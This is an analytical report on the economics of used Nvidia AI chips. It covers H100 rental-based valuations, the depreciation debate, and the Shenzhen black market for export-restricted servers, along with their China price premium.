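If the rent stayed at $3.28 an hour for all four years, a used H100 would earn about $17,700 a year after costs and be worth $56,700 today, more than twice what most sellers ask. The asking prices are probably lower because buyers and sellers both expect rents to fall.

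Ornn's prices for longer contracts give a rough idea of how far. In August 2026, its hourly price for a one-year H100 contract was 86.2 percent of the one-month price, and its three-year price was 68.2 percent. If the first year of the three-year contract is worth 86.2 percent, the second and third must average (3 × 68.2 − 86.2) / 2 = 59.2 percent. The same calculation with the five-year price gives about 47 percent for the fourth year.

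| Year | Rent per hour | Income after running costs | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.83 | $14,600 | $13,200 |
| 2 | $1.94 | $8,400 | $6,900 |
| 3 | $1.94 | $8,400 | $6,300 |
| 4 | $1.55 | $5,600 | $3,800 |
| Scrap | – | $700 | $500 |
| **Total** | | | **$30,700** |

The total almost matches Hashrate Index's $30,750 for an H100 in a refurbished server. The match is partly luck, because the contract prices are estimates by Ornn's analysts and may not be available to traders. A complete server is the right comparison because a loose module earns no rent.

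Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

| Change to the example | Value today |
|---|---|
| No change | $30,700 |
| Starting rent of $2.74, the transaction price in October 2026 | $23,000 |
| Starting rent of $2.10, as in December 2025 | $13,800 |
| Customers rent the chip 60 percent of the time | $19,000 |
| Two years of useful life left instead of four | $20,700 |

A GPU's value changes by a larger percentage than its rent because running costs stay the same. In this example, a 16 percent fall in hourly rent, from $3.28 to $2.74, reduces the GPU's value by 25 percent. Each ten-cent change in hourly rent changes the GPU's value by about $1,400.

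Rental and resale prices were both rising in the months before March 2026. Barkr argues that they have diverged, because H100 rents that month were 60 to 70 percent below their 2024 peak while its resale index was at a record. But rents peaked early in 2024 and the index only begins in July of that year, so Barkr is comparing a fall from the peak with a rise from a later and lower point.

The evidence better supports a weaker version of Barkr's claim, that resale prices move less than rents. In the example, an H100 is worth $13,800 at December 2025 rents, but a seller was asking $18,000 for unused modules that month, and used servers soon cost about $20,000 per GPU. Rents then rose by more than half, while used prices rose much less. Owners may have expected the low rents to be temporary. They may also have been slow to change their asking prices in either direction.

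### The fall in rents and the recovery of 2026

According to Barkr, H100 rents peaked near $8 an hour in early 2024, when AI developers were competing for the few chips available. Nvidia then shipped many more, more neoclouds opened, and rents fell. Amazon reportedly cut its H100 price by 44 percent in June 2025. By that December, Silicon Data's indexes had dropped to $2.10 an hour for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100.

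Most forecasters at the time expected prices to fall further. Introl expected the arrival of the B200, the main successor to the Hopper chips, to cut the value of used H100s by 10 to 20 percent. In early 2026, Philpot thought used A100s might lose another 10 to 15 percent of their value during the year.

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, an essay by the technology lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar, gives the most detailed argument for expecting low used prices. Nvidia now releases a new generation about every year, and each does more work per dollar, so Kshirsagar asks why anyone would rent a three-year-old H100. He compares this to Tesla's price cuts on new cars, after which used Teslas lost 25 to 30 percent of their value in a year.

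Kshirsagar also doubts that there are enough buyers. Most businesses rent computing power from cloud companies and have no data center to put a used H100 in. The companies that do have one are often the ones that want to sell. He argues that a data center with a limited power supply will eventually replace old chips even if they still work, because newer ones earn more from the same electricity.

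But the price of one-year H100 contracts rose almost 40 percent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s to rent, half of the providers it asked had none left. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, and a few signed for four more years.

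SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage mainly to demand. More people were using image and video generators, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and AI agents, which work through many steps and consume far more computing power than a chatbot. Supply problems made the shortage worse. Memory prices rose sharply in January, server makers raised their prices by even more, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters.

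The company has a financial interest in this account because it sells rental price data, advises lenders and arranges some GPU rentals. But its one-year index comes from a monthly survey of more than 100 market participants, and other sources show prices moving in the same direction. Ornn's H100 price rose 22 percent in a month to $3.28 in early September, although it had moved between the mid-$2 range and just over $3 within those 30 days.

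Kshirsagar's argument therefore failed as a short-term forecast, but his mechanism still makes sense. It depends on new chips arriving faster than demand grows, which did not happen in early 2026. He also overstated how far rents had already fallen when he wrote that they were down to running costs plus a small margin. An H100 that cost $0.60 an hour to run and rented for $2.10 was still quite profitable for anyone who already owned it.

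The power argument also looks weaker in the rental data than in the specifications. Kshirsagar cites a roughly 25-fold efficiency advantage for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips over the H100. But in September 2026 a Blackwell B200 rented for $6.75, only about twice as much as an H100. Nvidia's eight-GPU B200 server also draws more power, up to about 14 kilowatts compared with 10 for the H100 version, so a B200 earned roughly 1.5 times as much per kilowatt. That is a good reason to choose B200s for a new data center, but a weaker reason to remove H100s that are already running, especially when B200s are hard to buy.

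Old chips can be cheaper for some work. Ornn calculated the cost of running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that uses only a small share of its parameters for each token (word fragment). At September rents and full use, a million tokens of output cost $0.12 on an A100, $0.15 on a B200 and $0.27 on an H100. The A100 and H100 measurements came from different software setups, so the ranking is uncertain. With an older model that uses all of its parameters for each token, the B200 was clearly cheapest.

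By the end of November, the shortage showed signs of easing. In The Information, *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply", and *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that brokers had seen AI startups quietly trying to offload rented capacity. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 an hour, and thinks the new limits on remote access for Chinese companies could free up more chips for American customers.

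So far the weakness seems to be mostly in the newest chips, though one week of data is weak evidence. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that in the week to November 28, B300 rents fell 5.7 percent to $10.85 an hour, while H100 and H200 rents rose. If Blackwell rents keep falling, H100 rents will probably follow, because customers would have less reason to settle for an older chip.

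### How long does a GPU keep its value?

The same question matters to investors because cloud companies spread the cost of a GPU over the years they expect to use it. A $30,000 chip adds $5,000 a year to expenses if its expected life is six years, but $10,000 a year if it is three, which lowers reported profits.

The investor Michael Burry claims that large technology companies assume their hardware will last five or six years when it really lasts two or three. He estimates that they will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Philpot points out that the companies disagree about the right number. In early 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. The change reduced its net income by $677 million over nine months. Meta extended its estimate to five and a half years in the same quarter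 and recorded $2.9 billion less depreciation. Among neoclouds, the assumed life ranges from four years at Nebius to six at CoreWeave.

Used prices partly test Burry's claim that these chips have a useful life of two or three years. An owner who writes off a chip evenly over six years values it at one-third of its cost after four years and at zero after six. Silicon Data found in September 2026 that the H100 had lost less than half of its launch price about four years after release, according to MPAK, and that the A100 was down to a quarter of its launch price after six years. If Burry were right, both chips should have been close to scrap value.

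Barkr describes a different pattern, in which GPUs lose 30 to 40 percent of their list price in the first year and then hold steady for two to four years. In that case, the accounts would overstate the GPUs' value at first and understate it later. Silicon Data valued the B200 at 158 percent of its launch price about a year after release, which is hard to reconcile with Barkr's pattern and suggests that a shortage can outweigh the normal effect of age.

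The main weakness of the evidence against Burry is that 2026 prices reflect what buyers would pay during a shortage, and many of the chips in dispute will not be four years old until 2028 or later. Philpot estimates that large cloud companies spend over $300 billion a year on GPUs at around $35,000 each, which would be more than eight million chips. If even a third of those came up for sale within a short period, buyers would have to absorb far more used hardware than they ever have.

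Lenders cannot easily protect themselves against that. Nishball and colleagues note that no active derivatives market gives them a reference price for old GPUs, so each lender has to make its own forecast. Ornn's contract prices imply that on a five-year contract an A100 will keep 80 percent of its rent and an H100 will keep 60 percent. The A100 model will be more than eleven years old by the end of that contract. Ornn presents these numbers as support for long useful lives, but it has an interest in a market where people trade and hedge the rent of old chips.

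### What a price rise can and cannot show

Prices rise when buyers want more or when sellers offer less, and the price alone does not show which happened. The number of units sold helps distinguish the two, because it usually rises when demand grows and falls when supply shrinks.

According to Ornn, the A100 capacity that providers listed for rent grew by 13 percent between March and September 2026, the share in use rose from 74 to 90 percent, and the hourly price rose by 20 percent. The first two figures together mean that customers were renting about 37 percent more A100s in September than in March. Because price and quantity both rose, demand must have grown. However, Ornn only tracks on-demand rentals, and some of the additional A100s may have come off long contracts elsewhere.

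Used prices can also rise because new chips are hard to get. SemiAnalysis reported in the spring of 2026 that customers had already booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September, so a company that could not wait had a reason to pay more for an H100. The B200's price, at 158 percent of its launch level, also suggests that new chips were scarce.

Part of the increase may come from the servers' ordinary memory rather than the GPUs. SemiAnalysis expected some memory contract prices to reach about five times their level a year earlier. A typical eight-GPU H100 server contains about two terabytes of this memory, worth $1,250 per GPU at the $5 per gigabyte assumed for the eBay cluster.

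Nobody publishes the number of used chips sold. If the price of a used H100 rose from $22,000 to $26,000, monthly sales might have doubled because more neoclouds were buying, or halved because owners kept their chips to collect higher rents. The second explanation is plausible because SemiAnalysis found AI developers renewing their H100 contracts, and a chip under contract cannot go to a dealer. High prices may therefore mean that very few used H100s are for sale.

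Compute Exchange's chief executive told SiliconANGLE that limited inventory has kept the company from filling more than about 40 percent of the volume customers request. This is consistent with a shortage, but the figure may include rentals and duplicate requests. She expected supply to increase in 2027, possibly along with demand.

Prices are also a poor guide to where chips go. Export controls should lower the price of a used H100 in the United States, because a law-abiding seller cannot accept most offers from China. Barkr advises lenders to reduce their valuations for this reason and finds that they often forget to. Buyers who intend to smuggle chips to China, where they may fetch more, would push the US price back up, but so would an American neocloud that needed more capacity.

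## How are restricted Nvidia chips bought and sold in Shenzhen?

Buyers of restricted chips in Shenzhen usually start by asking at a market stall. Vendors rarely have the chips there, so they phone suppliers, quote a price and ask for a deposit. Reporters who visited the market in 2023 and 2026 collected many such offers but did not report seeing an A100 or a B300. The people who use and repair the chips provide better evidence of the trade. Chinese universities have published contracts for A100s and H100s, and two repair firms in Shenzhen say they can fix hundreds of Nvidia's AI chips a month.

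### Offers at the stalls

Huaqiangbei is a district of electronics malls in central Shenzhen, near the Hong Kong border. Deng's *China's Huaqiangbei electronics wholesale market sees surge in memory chip prices* calls its wholesale market the world's biggest. The malls include the SEG Electronics Market and the Electronic Technology Building, according to People's Daily Online's *Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei* (2026). Most of the trade is in ordinary goods such as smartwatches, drones and computer parts.

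Reuters' *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips* (2023) describes a visit to SEG Plaza, a skyscraper with ten floors of electronics shops. Nobody advertised A100s, but two vendors discreetly told the reporters they could supply small numbers at about twice the usual price. Only one of the ten vendors Reuters interviewed in Hong Kong and mainland China claimed it could get an H100. Some said they bought surplus stock from large American orders, which suggests the chips were new, but others warned that sellers were passing off refurbished chips as A100s.

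The best evidence in the Reuters report comes from Vinci Chow, an economist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, who said that his department had bought four A100 cards from local vendors for research. Chow was not selling chips, so he lacked the vendors' incentive to exaggerate what they can get.

Reuters also found a procurement website with about 40 sellers of A100s, most of them in Huaqiangbei, though several may have been offering the same stock. A month later, *Thriving underground market for high-end chips in China after US export ban* (Lim, 2023) reported listings on the Chinese shopping and social media sites Xiaohongshu, Pinduoduo and JD. By 2025, sellers on Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, were openly advertising everything from gaming cards to complete servers with Nvidia's B200 chips, according to 3DTested.

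When Lim's newspaper asked for an A100 in Huaqiangbei, some vendors recommended Chinese-made chips instead. They admitted that these were less powerful, but said that an A100 might come without a warranty. In August 2024, another vendor in the market offered to order restricted chips for delivery in two weeks, according to The Japan Times (2024). The delay suggests that he did not have them in stock.

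Sing Tao Daily's *在深圳華強北市場 報價比美國高五倍* (2026) describes a Washington Post visit to Shenzhen in November 2026, when the most wanted product was a server with eight B300s. One vendor first denied knowing where to find Nvidia's high-end chips, then made several phone calls and offered a server for 20 million yuan, at least five times the American price. Vendors in several other malls quoted similar prices.

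The vendors said the servers were in warehouses in Shenzhen and Hong Kong, and a buyer had to pay a deposit before seeing one. One vendor sent a photograph of sealed crates that supposedly contained B300s, but the Post could not verify that the chips were genuine. Sealed crates would normally mean new goods, but a photograph cannot show what is inside them or who owns them. The vendors' similar price quotes could mean that the going price was well known, or that they were all phoning the same few suppliers.

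Some less powerful chips that are also under US export controls were easier to find. Vendors displayed what looked like RTX 5090s, Nvidia's top gaming cards, and said they had RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards in stock. Both can run AI models.

Buying, selling and repairing Nvidia's GPUs is not illegal in China, according to Reuters, although bringing them through customs without approval may be. Vendors still try to avoid attention from the US and Chinese governments. A team from the American hardware-review site GamersNexus spent about three weeks in Hong Kong, Shenzhen and other cities in 2025 for *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025). Several people in the trade used the same Chinese idiom with the team, "open one eye, close one eye", which means to ignore something deliberately.

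### Middlemen who cannot find a server

Beyond the stalls, a buyer may meet many more middlemen who don't own a server. *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), followed several people trying to profit as middlemen from the B300 shortage. Others in the business had previously run restaurants or beauty salons, sold gold or mined Bitcoin.

One of them, Zhou Zijie, flew to Shenzhen in August 2026 after hearing that there might be 1,000 B300 servers in the city. A tip led him to a hotel where an owner of B300s was supposedly staying. He found 40 or 50 people in the lobby and on the street outside, all of them middlemen. More than two hours later, three of the owner's employees appeared with beer and snacks and sat watching the crowd.

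Zhou came closest to a deal at a warehouse near the Futian border crossing, where visitors had to leave their phones outside. The owner's representative would sell him one server only if he also ordered eight more for later delivery, and the talks failed. Zhou's commission would have been about $5,000, less than half a percent of the price. After almost two months, he had not completed a sale.

Zhang Yilin, another middleman, told the magazine that owners can't easily tell real buyers from competitors, curious onlookers and people who might report the sale. This gives owners a reason to use middlemen, since each additional one puts some distance between them and that risk.

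Buyers and sellers also distrust each other. The investor behind Zhou discussed sales only with customers who had shown a business license and bank records. One customer sent a forged bank statement, and larger companies refused to provide proof because earlier sellers had wasted their time. A company that Zhang was helping lost more than 8 million yuan on a memory-chip order when an intermediary emptied the Hong Kong account holding the payment and fled abroad.

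A signed contract gives the buyer limited protection when prices are rising quickly. A September 2026 contract for a B300 server set a penalty of 30 percent of the price if the seller resold the server to somebody else. Zhou described a seller who had agreed to deliver a server for 7 million yuan and could get 13 million from another buyer when it arrived. After refunding the first buyer and paying a penalty of 2.1 million, the seller would still be 3.9 million yuan better off. Zhou believed all the B300s available for immediate sale came from broken contracts. He had never bought one, so he may be wrong about how common the practice is.

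Some of the hardware seems to exist. In September Zhang visited three Hong Kong warehouses with a customer and counted at least four B300 servers, eight H100 servers and more than ten H200 servers. The magazine does not report the servers' condition. Zhang had reason to make his sources sound good, since he was looking for customers and asked the reporter to lend him 500 yuan.

The customer had come to buy four servers with AMD chips, which are also under US export controls. Zhang's group could not get the money to the seller, so an established trading company took over the payment, customs paperwork and transport for a share of the proceeds, and Zhang earned nothing. The sale suggests that a company with working bank accounts and import experience can complete deals that a freelance middleman cannot.

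It is less clear whether anyone can buy in bulk this way. Joshua Woodard, who founded the Shenzhen supply-chain consultancy Sparrows, told the Post that a large Chinese AI developer could find a supplier of B300-generation chips through Huaqiangbei and make a deal. A salesman who deals with Nvidia distributors told 财经杂志 that what he called the regular channels had a minimum order of 128 servers, or 1,024 GPUs. An order that large would probably bypass the stalls, although a vendor might still introduce the two sides.

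### Who buys the chips

The vendors the Post met said their customers were new startups, independent developers and foreign buyers. In 2023, vendors described a similar group to Reuters, including app developers, researchers and gamers, and one said Chinese local authorities also bought from him. Most of these customers need only a few GPUs, to run a model or adapt an existing one, and Chow's order of four A100s was typical. Training a large model from scratch could take tens of thousands of GPUs.

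Some buyers may come from countries under heavier US restrictions than China. A Huaqiangbei vendor named Cheng told the Post that Russians and Iranians had been buying from him for four or five years (Shalev, 2026, *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen*). Nvidia released the B300 only in 2025, so the earlier sales must have involved other chips, possibly A100s or gaming cards. Nobody appears to have confirmed Cheng's account.

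Large Chinese technology companies are less visible as buyers. The Standard reported in April 2026 that many of them avoided owning Nvidia hardware directly because they feared US sanctions. They can rent computing power from a smaller company instead, so the buyer in Shenzhen may be a little-known firm.

State institutions are easier to identify because many of them publish their purchases. C4ADS (2024) searched more than 100,000 procurement documents and found 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. A separate Reuters review found ten Chinese entities that had obtained them inside servers from Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte, according to investingLive. More recent records show that the purchases have continued:

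| Buyer | Date of record | Chips | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbin Institute of Technology | July 2025 | Eight A100s in a Super Micro system | Reuters |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | July 2025 to January 2026 | Four A100s | C4ADS |
| Shanghai Maritime University | July 2025 to January 2026 | Two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards (tender only) | C4ADS |
| Beihang University | March 2026 | Four A100s in a Super Micro workstation | Reuters |
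| Tsinghua University | November 2025 to May 2026 | A100s and H100s, number not published | WireScreen |

Baptista (2026) reported the Harbin and Beihang purchases for Reuters, adding that both universities have links to the Chinese military and are on a US export blacklist. It was not clear how either had obtained the servers. WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026) found the Tsinghua contracts among 54 procurement records. WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses, reports that the suppliers ranged from established server companies to recently founded firms.

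C4ADS counted at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in contracts from July 2025 to January 2026. The buyers were universities and research institutions in at least six cities. Many of the chips were part of large orders with dozens of other products, often placed through regional resellers not authorized by Nvidia. A search for large GPU purchases would miss a contract in which four A100s are a minor item among furniture, screens and software.

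C4ADS (2026) argues that the true number is almost certainly higher because it counted only chips named in the documents. That is reasonable, but some of its published examples are weaker evidence than the total suggests. The Shanghai Maritime entry was a tender that the university had not yet awarded, and another entry lists network equipment, storage and a Huawei server but names no Nvidia GPU.

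Military buyers may also hide the chips on purpose. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, traced a network of 374 companies through more than 3,800 military and government procurement records. He found that the records often presented servers with American chips as "domestic" Chinese systems, and that military units were relying more on intermediaries, shell companies and rented computing power.

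These records are good evidence that state institutions kept buying restricted chips, but they don't show that the chips passed through Shenzhen. The published findings also don't show which chips were second-hand. The A100s may have arrived before the export controls, but the Tsinghua H100s probably did not.

### How repair shops keep old chips on the market

Nvidia usually replaces a faulty GPU that is still under warranty, but US law forbids it to repair or replace restricted chips in China. Local repair shops now do this work for companies that buy the chips in Shenzhen.

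BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a Reuters report from July 2025, describes two Shenzhen companies that repair these chips. The two companies estimated that about a dozen firms offered such repairs. One of the two had fixed gaming GPUs for 15 years and started on AI chips in late 2024. By mid-2025 it was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. The other had moved from renting out GPUs to repairing them and could handle up to 200 chips a month.

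Both companies said they mostly repaired H100s, which are stronger evidence of past smuggling than A100s. But the companies reported the monthly figures themselves, and the same chip may come back for repair more than once.

Technicians first run software tests to find the fault, then repair the circuit board, fix memory faults or replace broken parts. GamersNexus visited independent shops that salvaged components from dead boards of restricted GPUs. One repairer thought it was "no big deal" to remove a GPU from its board and replace the solder balls that connect the two.

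Memory faults are probably the hardest to repair. On a gaming card, the memory chips are separate from the processor, so a technician can replace one or install higher-capacity ones. GamersNexus found shops that added memory to Nvidia cards this way. An A100 or H100 has its memory in the same package as the processor, so a repairer may have to transfer the whole package from another board. Dead boards and damaged modules are therefore worth buying for parts.

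The larger firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $2,800) per GPU for repairs in 2025. That is about 5 to 13 percent of the price of a used H100 module outside China in late 2026, and 15 to 40 percent of the price of a used 80 GB A100. Most owners would therefore repair an H100, but might not repair an A100 with a serious fault.

Repair also makes it easier to sell chips that still work. In 2023 a Guangdong seller told Lim that A100s no longer had authorized agents in China, so any guarantee had to come from the seller. Sellers who can send faulty chips to a local repair shop take less risk in offering a guarantee. A buyer without a guarantee also risks less if a typical repair costs a tenth of the chip's original price.

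Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. If every chip failed that often, 20 to 50 percent would need repair each year, far more than the 9 percent annual failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 training run. Some H100s and A100s in China had been running around the clock for years, and poor cooling or rough transport may also have damaged some. Repairers mostly see chips that have failed, so they may also underestimate how long the others last.

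Nvidia disputes that repair shops can replace its support. A spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and technical help was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically." Many owners seem to disagree, since they pay these shops for repairs, although a shop that can fix one GPU may not be able to keep thousands working together.

### Used chips rebuilt to run AI models

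In 2025 Chinese companies were also taking apart used A100 and H100 hardware and rebuilding it into cheaper systems for inference, which means running a finished model rather than training one. *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown*, a Tom's Hardware article based on reporting in the Taiwanese newspaper Digitimes, described a surge in this business. Demand grew after Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker relative of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The Tom's Hardware article does not give the number of systems built.

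Older chips are at less of a disadvantage in inference than in training. To produce each token, a chip has to read the language model's parameters from memory, so memory speed often matters more than processor speed. An 80 GB A100 reads about 2,000 gigabytes per second, so with a 60 GB model it can produce at most 2,000 / 60 = 33 tokens per second for a single user. An H100 module reads 3,350 gigabytes per second and can reach 56. That makes the H100 about 1.7 times as fast in this case, although it can be up to six times as fast in training.

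Real systems serve many users at once and produce more tokens in total, which makes the processor matter more. But A100s are still useful to a company that runs a chatbot, and Nvidia's software supports them without special changes.

Tom's Hardware concludes that even a rebuilt A100 was more attractive to Chinese buyers than a new H20. That is probably true only for some work. The H20 is slower than the A100 at common 16-bit calculations, but its memory is about twice as fast, so it should produce tokens faster for a single user. Buyers may have chosen A100s because they could get them more cheaply or without attracting regulators' attention.

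Demand for old servers continued into 2026. By June, some A100 servers in China cost three times as much as in late 2025, according to chip traders cited by Tom's Hardware. Buyers were also modifying gaming cards for inference.

### What resellers offered when B300s ran out

In early December 2026, Shenzhen resellers said they had run out of B300 servers and that customers who wanted something immediately would have to buy H200s, H100s or A100s. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) attributes this to the South China Morning Post. About a week earlier, the Washington Post had reported offers of B300s in several malls.

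Both accounts may be accurate. The vendors who spoke to the Post did not show a server, and at least one had to phone suppliers before quoting a price. They may have been offering to find B300s, while the December resellers meant what they could deliver immediately. The last available servers may also have sold in the meantime. Resellers have a motive to call a product sold out to sell something else, but a B300 sale would probably have earned them more.

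The shortage occurred even though B300s were available elsewhere in Asia, and getting them into China was probably harder than finding them. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers offered thousands of B300s after the new US rule on remote access took effect on November 19. Two people told CNBC that these chips had been meant for data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

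The older chips seem to have been easier to find. In September, Zhang counted more H100 and H200 servers than B300 servers in the Hong Kong warehouses. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that some Chinese companies considered buying H200s on the black market early in 2026, when customs was holding up licensed ones. The new H200s that AsiaOne described as waiting in Hong Kong would be an obvious source, but there is no public evidence that resellers obtained any.

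The December account does not specify whether the H200s, H100s and A100s were new or used. The A100s were probably used, given the model's age. The H100s could have been either, since some traders may still have had unopened stock.

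## What does the price gap between China and the United States show?

In late November 2026, sellers in Shenzhen were asking five or six times the American price for a server with eight B300s. A year earlier, the same server cost less than 20 percent more in China than in the United States. US rules already forbade shipping it to China without a license, so the rules alone cannot explain why the gap grew. It grew as smuggling got harder, Chinese companies needed more computing power, and Beijing kept out most of the H200s that Washington had approved.

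The gap seems much smaller for used A100s, although the main report on their recent price in China does not state how many chips each server holds.

### Prices in China since 2023

The China premium is the price of a chip or server in China divided by its US price at the same time. A premium of 1 means there is no gap.

In 2023, two Huaqiangbei vendors offered Reuters A100s for $20,000 each, when the usual price was about $10,000, according to TechSpot. By 2024 the gap had mostly closed. H100s sold in China for $23,000 to $30,000, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s AI Chip Renting Services In China Are Much Cheaper*. That was no more than a new H100 cost in the United States.

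Chinese data centers charged about $6 an hour to rent a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. Wccftech attributes the low rents to easily available smuggled chips. But many of China's A100s arrived before the export controls, so the low rents are weaker evidence of smuggling than the H100 prices.

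The B300 began shipping in September 2025, and its price in China nearly doubled between late 2025 and April 2026 (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026, *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China*, Reuters). The Financial Times found a further rise by June, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*. The FT also reported on A100 servers, whose prices appear in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. The November figures come from Downing (2026), *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, and Ferreira (2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

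| Date | Goods | Condition | Price in China | US price | China premium | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | One A100 | Not stated | $20,000 | $10,000 | 2.0 | TechSpot |
| 2024 | One H100 | Not stated | $23,000–30,000 | $25,000–40,000 (new) | About 1 or less | Wccftech |
| Late 2025 | A100 server | Probably used | 200,000 yuan ($29,000) | Depends on number of chips | – | Tom's Hardware |
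| Late 2025 | B300 server | Probably new | 4 million yuan ($590,000) | $500,000 | 1.2 | Pan and colleagues |
| April 2026 | B300 server | Probably new | 7 million yuan ($1.0 million) | $550,000 | 1.9 | Pan and colleagues |
| June 2026 | A100 server | Probably used | Up to 600,000 yuan ($88,000) | Depends on number of chips | – | Tom's Hardware |
| June 2026 | B300 server | Probably new | Over 8 million yuan ($1.2 million) | $400,000–550,000 | 2.1–2.9 | OODA Loop |
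| September 2026 | B300 server | Probably new | Over 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) | $550,000 | 4.1 | 财经杂志 |
| October 10, 2026 | B300 server | Probably new | Over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | $550,000 | 4.6 | 财经杂志 |
| November 9, 2026 | B300 server | Probably new | $2.8 million | $550,000 | 5.1 | Downing |
| Late November 2026 | B300 server | Probably new | Up to $3.4 million | $550,000 | Up to 6.2 | Ferreira |
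| Early December 2026 | B300 server | Probably new | $3.0 million | $550,000 | 5.5 | 方 |

The dollar figures use Reuters' rate of 6.83 yuan per dollar up to June and a rate of 6.7 from September, which is close to the one 财经杂志 used. The 20 million yuan that vendors quoted to the Washington Post in November is therefore about $3 million. The $550,000 US price dates from April, but 财经杂志 was still using it in October.

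The Chinese prices are asking prices or traders' recollections, and several reports may rely on the same few traders. The US price is also uncertain. Reuters put it at $550,000 and the FT at about $400,000, so the June price in China could be anywhere from 2.1 to 2.9 times the US price.

The $2.8 million item that Downing's headline calls a "rack" was almost certainly an eight-GPU server, because 财经杂志 had reported a price of $2.5 million for one a month earlier. A full rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips sold for $2.8 million to $3.4 million earlier in 2026, according to *英伟达，服务器被曝涨价* (财联社, 2026), so if Downing meant a full rack, there would be no premium.

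### How much of the price is risk?

A dealer who smuggles servers has to charge enough for the ones that arrive to pay for the ones that do not. In a simple model:

Chinese price = (foreign price + costs + margin) / (1 − chance of losing the goods)

Suppose a dealer buys ten servers and customs officers seize two. The dealer must recover the cost of all ten by selling eight, so each sale must cover 10/8 = 1.25 times the cost of one server. That cost includes freight, taxes and payments to helpers. The margin is the dealer's profit on each server bought.

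With costs and margin set to zero, the model gives the highest loss rate at which a dealer could still break even. For a server that cost $550,000 abroad and $1 million in China in April 2026, that rate is 1 − 550,000 / 1,000,000 = 45 percent. If the price in China is $3 million, the rate is 82 percent.

The next table also shows the dealer's profit if customs seizes 20 percent of the servers and each server costs $100,000 to move. These assumptions are more realistic, but they are only illustrative.

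| | Late 2025 | April 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price in China | $590,000 | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Foreign price | $500,000 | $550,000 | $550,000 |
| Highest loss rate at break-even | 15% | 45% | 82% |
| Profit per server bought, under the assumptions above | −$130,000 | $150,000 | $1,750,000 |

The late 2025 column may be the most informative. A dealer then had only about $90,000 per server to cover freight, taxes, seizures and profit, and would have lost money under these assumptions. Dealers kept smuggling, so it must have been cheaper and safer than assumed.

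The 82 percent figure, by contrast, is hard to believe as a measure of risk, because it would mean that only 18 of every 100 servers reached Shenzhen. In a contract from September 8, which 财经杂志 examined, a supplier promised delivery in four to eight weeks and agreed to a penalty of 5 percent of the price for lateness. A supplier who expected to lose four out of five servers would probably not accept those terms.

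The same contract provides a better test of the effect of smuggling risk. It set a price of 10.3 million yuan, including tax, for a server to be delivered later, when one already in Shenzhen cost over 15 million. The supplier still had to get the ordered server across the border and would presumably charge for that risk, so if smuggling risk explained most of the price, the two should have cost about the same. Buyers were instead paying almost 5 million yuan more to have a server immediately.

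Some of that difference reflects buyers' distrust of suppliers, who might break the contract and sell to someone else. Buyers would therefore pay less for a promised server than for one they could inspect. This risk is separate from seizure and exists mainly because the price was rising so fast. In early August, the same source had offered servers for delivery in 8 to 12 weeks at 9.06 million yuan.

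Most of the increase since April is probably extra profit that sellers can make because buyers have few alternatives. 财经杂志 found that the large profits went to transit companies based outside mainland China, which obtain servers from approved buyers, rather than to Shenzhen's freelance middlemen.

The model leaves out what smugglers can lose besides the goods. A smuggler who expects to lose only one server in twenty may still demand a large margin to compensate for the risk of prison. That compensation looks like profit in the model, but it is a cost of enforcement.

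The model also includes only one dealer. If three dealers in a row each add 20 percent, a $550,000 server reaches the final buyer at $950,000, almost the April price, even without any seizures. It would take more than nine such dealers to reach $3 million, so ordinary markups cannot explain the November price either.

### Would anyone pay $3 million?

Rental income gives a rough idea of what a server is worth to its owner. In April 2026, a B300 server in China rented for as much as 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, according to Pan and colleagues. At that rate, a buyer who paid 7 million yuan would recover the money in 37 months, before electricity and other running costs. A buyer who had paid 4 million yuan a few months earlier would recover it in 21 months.

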